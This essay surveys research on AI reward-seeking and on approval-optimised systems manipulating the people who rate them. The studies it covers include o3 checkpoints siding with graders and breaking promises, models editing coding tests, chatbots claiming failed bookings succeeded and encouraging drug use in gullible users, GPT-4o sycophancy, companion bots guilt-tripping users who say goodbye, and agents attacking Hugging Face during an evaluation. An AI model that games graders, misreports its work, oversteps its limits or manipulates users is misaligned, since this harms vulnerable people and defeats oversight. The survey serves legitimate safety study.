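The difference between a fitness-seeker and a kludge could matter a lot for people. A capable reward-seeker would have reason to look for creative new ways of getting reward. According to the follow-up, a kludge is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies very competently, because training tuned its drives to familiar situations. A chatbot with a habit of flattering users might therefore never develop a plan to fill the world with flattered users.

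The same follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out what AIs might conclude when they reflect on their own motives, which could turn out to be the main influence on them. The author also expects something like culture to shape AIs' motives once they can remember more, learn continually and communicate with each other better. The effect is hard to predict. Reflection might turn a mix of drives into one coherent goal, or it might lead an AI to decide, as many people have, that wanting approval is a weakness.

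### Experiments on reward-seeking

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model beliefs about what reward models prefer. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the model then generalised to behave accordingly. A model can therefore act on beliefs about what its graders like, at least when researchers have deliberately instilled those beliefs. This does not show how often ordinary training produces the same tendency.

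Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tackled that question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its designers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too.

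The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. One copy read that OpenAI's automated code grader preferred one of two interchangeable ways of building a list in Python, while users preferred the other. The second copy read the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. The main measure was how much more often a style was used by the copy that believed the grader preferred it than by the copy that believed users did. A large positive gap meant the model sided with the grader. In other versions, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

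They applied this test to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the balance between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. In this run, then, training led the model to give more weight to an automated grader relative to what people wanted.

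Another test, this one of honesty, had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks finished. An early checkpoint was much less sensitive to what it had read, breaking its promise 40% and 24% of the time.

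The 87% was close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any documents, so learning that the grader valued results did not make it much less honest. Coming to believe that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On the list-building choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other model, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

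To check their method, the researchers also built one model to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In three of the four sets of coding tests, the model built to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this partly to weak training and partly to the original model's lean towards the grader. More varied training data reduced the lean. This result comes from only one artificial model, but it gives no reason to think that a goal of pleasing users is especially easy to instil.

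These results are good evidence that some models act on what they believe a grader rewards. They don't establish that any model wants reward as an end in itself, because the test can't distinguish that from wanting reward as a means. The trend during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether a model would keep good values when trained with a bad reward. The researchers first trained an open-weight OpenAI model to follow a short constitution, which told it to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. The constitution also told it to prefer certain cheeses and be pro-American, because those odd preferences would be easy to detect. The training worked well enough that the model almost always chose the right cheese. The researchers then rewarded it for breaking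 the rules.

In one test, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests that came in a particular format. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and they caught up by step 120. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that their rules did not apply to the case, compared with 34% for the original model. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat on coding tasks when cheating was rewarded, but they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding ones.

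This fits Turner's picture better than it fits a single desire for reward. Reward changed behaviour most in the situations where the researchers applied it, and some older tendencies survived elsewhere. A determined reward-seeker would presumably have cheated on the written tasks too, since their prompts described how to exploit the grading. But the experiment measured behaviour rather than goals, so other explanations are possible.

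### Training without human raters

The grader in the o3 experiments was a program. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* lists several sources of reward for language models: automatic checks of the answer, direct human judgement, a reward model, or another language model acting as a judge. RLHF with a reward model already puts one machine between the human rater and the AI, and automatic checks may involve no rater at all.

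*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a simple example. A language model answers short factual questions, and either an answer key or another language model grades the answers. No person rates anything. The model gets 1 point if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 for replying "I don't know". Answering therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the chance of acceptance is above one half. A false answer gets the full point if a judge model accepts it.

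Automatic checks work best when someone already has the right answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, but automated grading is spreading beyond such cases. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a language-model grader that uses a list of common reasoning errors, for fields where correct answers are scarce. According to the paper, a small model trained with this grader did better than one trained with an ordinary language-model judge and, in mathematics, better than one trained against known answers.

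Cotra had expected training to use a mixture of human and automated rewards, and compared it to a boss who judges employees partly by their sales figures. But she thought human feedback would be especially important. The more training relies on tests and judge models, the less reason there is to expect an AI to end up seeking human approval. It might instead come to care about passing tests, or about another model's verdict. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

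An AI could learn a goal about human approval even if only automated graders had ever rated its work. Developers often train these graders partly on human ratings and tell them to assess replies as a careful person would. For an AI that had to satisfy many such graders, "what a person would approve of" might be the simplest summary of what they all rewarded. But a hypothetical person's approval might satisfy this goal just as well, and that doesn't require anyone to be alive.

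### How likely a human-response goal is

An AI trained roughly as today's leading models are seems more likely to develop a mixture of drives than a single final goal. Different parts of training reward different things, and the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained kept traces of several. The mixture would probably include drives to complete tasks and might well include some liking for approval, since much training still rewards pleasing people.

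If one goal came to dominate, there is currently more evidence that it would be about scores or graders than about people's responses. A goal about scores or graders would also be useful in nearly all of training, whereas human approval matters only where a person, or something imitating a person, is the judge. A goal about completing tasks has a similar advantage, because finishing the task usually earns the score.

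A system trained mostly on human reactions would be more likely to acquire such a goal. Chai's scoring network learned only from what users did next, so a planning system trained on such a score would be rewarded for little else. If companion chatbots became superintelligent before other AIs did, a final goal about users' replies would be a serious possibility, and so would a collection of conversational habits. But the systems closest to doing independent research seem more likely to become superintelligent first, and much of their training is in coding and mathematics.

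An AI that wanted human approval as one goal among many would still have some reason to keep people in existence. How much that helped people would depend on what its other goals required and whether it was content with approval they gave freely.

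## Why would an AI that wants approval change the people who give it?

An AI that wants approval can get more of it by doing better work or by making people easier to please, because approval depends on the person as well as on the service. A system that searches widely for ways to get approval will therefore find ways of changing people too. Hibbard accepted in 2012 that an AI built to his design would modify people to make them easier to please.

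Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that much simpler systems already change their users. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he discussed the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, many of which try to maximise clicks. He argued that such an algorithm does better by sending people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else" than by showing them what already interests them, because the changed person is more likely to click on whatever it sends later.

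The algorithm can do this without understanding people. In the World Economic Forum's podcast of the interview, Russell explained that each person is just a click history to the algorithm, perhaps the last thousand items and whether they clicked on each. Training favours whichever choices lead to the most clicks in the long run. If a sequence of videos tends to make people more predictable, and predictable people click more, training will favour that sequence. Russell called the resulting polarisation a by-product that the platforms probably didn't intend. He expected algorithms that understood human psychology to be much more effective, so better AI would lead to worse outcomes.

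He was more cautious about the evidence. The platforms keep their data private, and he called outsiders' findings suggestive but not conclusive. His claim that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people rested on mathematical models. His caution seems right, because changing someone's tastes takes time and often fails. A recommender that is still learning a user's tastes can probably gain more clicks by learning them faster than by changing them.

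*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system's incentive to change people depends on its power to do so. Influence isn't worth attempting if it is difficult or impossible, but a system that can influence people easily will often have a reason to. A superintelligence would be able to do it easily. It would also learn people's existing tastes quickly, and after that, most of the approval it could still gain might have to come from changing those tastes.

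### When grooming pays

Suppose an AI talks to one person for 100 sessions, and the person rates each session from 0 to 1. The AI wants the highest total approval. If it serves the person honestly, it gets 0.6 a session, or 60 in total. It could instead spend the first ten sessions grooming the person, perhaps by teaching them to distrust their friends and depend on its praise. The person dislikes these sessions and rates them 0.2, but rates every later session 0.95, so the total is 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.95 = 87.5.

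Grooming loses 0.4 in each of the first ten sessions and gains 0.35 in each later one. It therefore pays only if the relationship lasts beyond about 21 sessions. More generally, it pays when

n > k(1 + c/g)

where n is the total number of sessions, k is the number spent on grooming, c is the approval lost in each of those, and g is the approval gained in each later session. A more capable AI could reduce both k and c. If it could achieve the same change in a single session, grooming would pay from the third session onwards.

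Suppose the person, judging by their original values, would have rated the later sessions at only 0.3. By those values the groomed path is worth 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.3 = 29, less than half the value of honest service. The AI would still record 87.5. Nobody has faked a rating or forced the person to press anything, and the person sincerely approves from the eleventh session on.

The example assumes that grooming always works. Suppose it sometimes fails, and the person then goes back to rating honest service at 0.6. Over 100 sessions, grooming would still get the AI more approval on average than honest service if it worked more than about 13% of the time. But if a failed attempt made the person leave for good, it would have to work more than about 68% of the time. People who can leave easily are therefore much safer from this kind of AI, so the AI has a reason to make leaving difficult.

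### Approval from a person who can change

Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the standard model doesn't account for people changing their minds.

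Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person to the process. Besides the state of the world, s, their model tracks a "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

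and the reward for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

An instruction to maximise reward is now incomplete, because it doesn't specify which version of the person should judge. If the person judges each step as they are at the time, the AI maximises the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. In the grooming example, grooming then totals 87.5 and honesty 60, so the AI should groom. If the person's initial state θ₀ judges every step, grooming totals 29 and honesty 60, so the AI should be honest. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

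They also prove a result about long horizons in a simple case where the person has two possible cognitive states, the effects of actions are certain, and the AI can move the person from one state to the other but not back. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, and it plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. The grooming example fits this if the grooming is permanent, since 0.95 is higher than 0.6 and the reward lost in the first ten sessions matters less as the relationship goes on.

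Making AIs plan only a short way ahead might help, but it causes other problems. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, because users click now and lose trust later. Planning further ahead lets it account for that loss and avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

Judging everything by the person's initial values has problems too. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. Under real-time reward, which uses Bob's values at the time of each exposure, the total becomes positive at the third exposure, so the AI has a reason to convert him. Under initial reward, which uses only the values he started with, the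 AI would leave him alone, as it should. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, it would keep him one, and if he later stopped believing the theories, it would convert him back.

Optimizing for initial reward doesn't always remove the incentive to change people either. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that served his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet, which would change what he wants, and would keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop.

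Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in all and found a serious fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to turn them into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores every earlier objection, so it gives even more freedom to change them |
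| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views or pursue an early wish that makes them miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop better values than that, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their values develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
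| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Still allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as a better-informed one | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often allows only doing nothing |

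The last of these, which they designed themselves, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome, but it also lets versions who never come to exist veto a policy. If a groomed version of the person would rate honest service below no service, the rule would reject honest service, even if the AI never groomed anyone.

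The eight objectives don't cover every possible goal. The examples are tiny, and they prove that each objective can go wrong, not that it usually would. The model also assumes that the AI knows exactly how people's values change, which no real system does. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because even perfect knowledge wouldn't settle which version of a person to serve. They are right about that, but their argument doesn't show how much a real system could gain by changing people, which is an empirical question.

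### What simulated recommenders learned

A system that predicts clicks can score better by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning algorithms change their users in this way. They call an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would improve the system's score but the way the system learns keeps it from discovering this. For example, a recommender that learns only from the effect of its current choice might never learn to change its users, even though doing so would improve its score. The researchers investigated what could reveal such an incentive.

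One of their tests was a game that a learner played against its own previous move. In each round it could cooperate or defect. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating earned a whole point more in the next round. A learner maximizing its points over time should therefore cooperate, and one maximizing only the current round's points should defect. The researchers set up the learners to maximize only the current round's points, and with a basic algorithm they defected as intended.

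The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners in large groups often cooperated. The algorithm inside each learner still ignored the future, but learners that tended to cooperate were in better circumstances when the scores were compared, so more copies of them survived. Another basic algorithm cooperated most of the time in three out of five runs without this selection. These results suggest that designing a system to ignore the future isn't enough to make it act short-sightedly.

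Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Selection among recommenders made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Selection increased this change only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, it led to less change than ordinary training. This fits Russell's worry that better algorithms would do more harm, though it comes from one small simulation. The researchers also built the effect of recommendations on users into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers change.

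Companies carry out this kind of selection too. CharacterFlywheel's developers, for instance, compared new versions of the chat model in week-long tests of engagement. A version that did well by changing users' tastes during the week would have counted as an improvement, even if nobody had designed the chatbot to plan beyond its next reply.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes gradually moved towards whatever they expected the site to offer. Users with particular tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned for long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the site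 had shown them random items.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner had the same effect as the grooming in the invented example. It got more engagement than the short-sighted recommender by shifting users toward tastes that were easy to satisfy, and the result had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less far. Training the planner on all three scores mostly prevented this. Engagement fell by about 30%, which the researchers described as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it.

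Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result, in which a standard learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed simulated users' tastes. These simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can find this strategy when it is available and rewarded, but weak evidence about how often it is rewarded with real people.

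### Teaching, friendship and manipulation

People change each other all the time, and they often want to be changed. A good teacher gets pupils interested in things that used to bore them, and friends pick up each other's tastes. An AI would be useless as a tutor if it never changed anyone, and it would be a strange companion too.

A piano teacher could produce the same numbers as the grooming example. The pupil hates ten lessons of scales and rates them 0.2, then falls in love with the music and rates every later lesson 0.95. As a beginner who only liked pop songs, the pupil would have rated those later lessons 0.3. Most people would think the teacher had done well. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the general point that changing the story behind an example, but not the mathematics, can make the same influence seem desirable. So we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the influence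 was legitimate.

Russell told the World Economic Forum that an AI can't simply be told to leave people's preferences alone, because even reading the *Financial Times* changes them. Most people think that university and travel usually change people for the better and that cults change them for the worse, but he knew of no good general account of the difference. Preventing change can also do harm. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor obstruct legitimate ones. Someone brought up with a prejudice should be able to lose it, even if their assistant learned their preferences while they still held it.

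Asking the changed person whether they approve doesn't help much, because successful manipulation produces approval. As Russell noted, people whom social media has turned into extremists don't resent it, since they think they were deluded before. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. The original Alice would have been horrified. But the earlier self's view can't always be decisive either, since people have good reason to be glad that their younger selves couldn't prevent them from changing.

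Secrecy is another possible test of manipulation. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), the most influential definition of manipulation in the field is "hidden influence". The paper accepts secrecy as a useful indicator but warns against relying on it too heavily. Flattery can work on people who know they are being flattered, and a novel can change readers' views without their noticing and without manipulating them.

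Testing for intent has similar limits. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cites a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. That would cover an AI that deliberately groomed people. But in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the harmful behaviour came from selection among learners that didn't plan at all. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty of how to judge influence that no human intended.

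*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount of influence instead. There would be one limit on how far an AI could shift a person's preferences in total and another on any single step. These limits would depend on the setting, so an educational AI might be allowed to change a pupil as much as a human tutor does. This would rule out sudden conversions, but it restricts how much a person changes, not how the AI changes them. It could therefore block a good argument that rightly changes someone's mind in an afternoon, yet allow a patient groomer who stays within the limits.

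A more promising test is whether the influence works through the person's judgement. On this view, manipulation means bypassing people's judgement to change what they believe, want or feel, in order to get a response from them. The piano pupil could compare teachers, complain about the scales or give up, whereas the groomed person learned to distrust the friends who might have warned them. Friendship is a harder case because people rarely weigh up the reasons before taking on a friend's tastes. They can usually disagree with a friend or see less of them, though.

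An AI that wanted nothing but approval would care how well people understood its work only where that affected their approval. It might well teach them, since people who understand good work sometimes appreciate it more. But education also makes people more critical, and a good teacher accepts that some pupils will end up disagreeing with them. If a well-informed person would rate the AI's work 0.7 and a credulous one would rate it 0.95, the AI would have a reason to keep people credulous.

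## What do systems trained for approval and engagement do to people today?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot trained on user ratings would learn to exploit credulous people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. The chatbot had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all the tasks.

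In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the researchers then adjusted it using the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

The researchers picked four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

| Task | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs, violence or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
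| Booking | An attempt to book a ticket fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or suggest that the trip is a bad idea |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot picked up these habits within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of Meta's, also picked up harmful habits.

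The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how often real people would. They called the advice task unrealistic because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. The more informative result is how easily the ratings overrode safety training. The chatbot found the best-rated replies only through random variation in what it wrote, and its safety training discouraged many of them.

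### One user in fifty

Most people would probably not thank a chatbot therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy task in which only some users did, as few as 2%. The chatbot saw background information implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions. After training, it encouraged the susceptible users' harmful habits and gave the others sensible advice. The result held even when the background information didn't mention gullibility.

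Some invented numbers show why such a small group is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 on average and harmful encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users rate good advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. With 2% of users susceptible, the average ratings are:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

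Encouraging everyone would ruin the chatbot's ratings, but a chatbot that can tell users apart can encourage only some of them. This targeting raises the average rating by only 0.012, but it doesn't lower ordinary users' ratings, so the ratings don't discourage it. A company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

Standard tests can miss this behaviour for much the same reason. The researchers ran their trained chatbots on public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests). The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model.

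The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing standard safety examples into the training, in some runs as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Another language model read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. With this filter, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed much of the blatant behaviour, but the chatbot still learned to write harmful replies from the borderline cases that got through.

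These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful, so slow grooming did not appear in this experiment. The researchers blamed their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

Williams and colleagues did not use real users, partly because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. Manipulating hired evaluators should be harder than manipulating users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answers.

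### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

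In this update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no test that isolates the effect of the ratings. The episode is consistent with the Llama experiment but doesn't confirm that ratings were the main cause.

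Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally showed good results, but none of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

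User approval had therefore helped shape the model and then served as evidence that it was ready for release. OpenAI later said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests went well.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less when a system changes what satisfies them, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of an assistant that soothed Alice until she stopped caring about her diet.

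The company caught this failure quickly because it was blatant and widespread. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, far fewer people would have noticed, and those most affected might have been the least likely to complain.

### Advice from an agreeable chatbot

OpenAI's test users were not unusual in liking a model that agreed with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

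The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Random answers would have produced about the same rate, so this result is weaker evidence of a lean towards approval than the models' replies to general requests for advice, where they also approved more often than people did. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

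Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a supportive or a critical chatbot, over eight exchanges. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, or about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, in which people had less at stake.

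Telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to these results, and neither did a warmer tone. Labeling a reply "written by AI" may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated these replies 9% higher for quality, were 13% more inclined to use the flattering AI again for similar questions, and trusted it more. Participants mentioned objectivity about as often whether the chatbot had supported or criticised them, so many apparently mistook flattery for an impartial opinion.

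In the live experiment, however, the researchers had told the critical chatbot to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the 25% gap may therefore come from criticism making people feel worse about themselves, and some of the preference for the flattering chatbot may come from a dislike of being told off. A balanced chatbot would have been a better comparison. The study also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, which is weak evidence for the "dependence" in its title.

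### How people rate real conversations

Researchers have also looked at the ratings people give in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't tell whether harm had followed.

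Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would still be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

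In these conversations, the chatbot most often agreed too readily with what users already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution, and seldom invented things. Users tended to ask for agreement, build on the answer and ask again. Others had the chatbot write their messages to partners or relatives and sent them almost word for word. Some regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". Clear signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

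Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for each of the three kinds of risk. So did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, as expected, since the researchers identified those cases partly by signs of regret. The pattern suggests that a company can use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but not delusions that they still believe.

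This is better evidence about real people than a simulation can provide, but people choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose during 2025, particularly from around June, and the researchers couldn't establish why. New models, more vulnerable users and a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot could all have contributed.

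Another test in the same study qualifies the Llama results. Sharma and colleagues invented 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, and had Claude write 32 replies to each. They then selected replies using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how often replies were disempowering. A company's full reward can therefore be roughly neutral even where raw user ratings favour disempowering replies. This agrees with OpenAI's account, in which the main reward signal had held back what user ratings encouraged. But a neutral reward does not protect people from bad habits the chatbot already has.

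### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

A score like Chai's ought to favour almost any reply that keeps someone from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how Chai and five other companion apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app.

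On five of the apps, the chatbots tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37.4% of cases. They made the user feel guilty, hinted at something interesting still to come, ignored the goodbye or acted out blocking the way. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Chai's low rate suggests that one fact about an app's training is not enough to predict how it behaves. Chatbots on the sixth app, a wellbeing service named Flourish, never tried to keep the user from leaving.

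The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The bot answered each person with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
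| Says there is one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics made people stay longer. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the person replied to one of the manipulative messages. In about 75% of these, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, as if the chatbot might be hurt.

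By Chai's original measure, every one of those conversations would have counted as a success because the user wrote back, and a reply like "I said I'm leaving" would have scored the same as one from a user enjoying the conversation.

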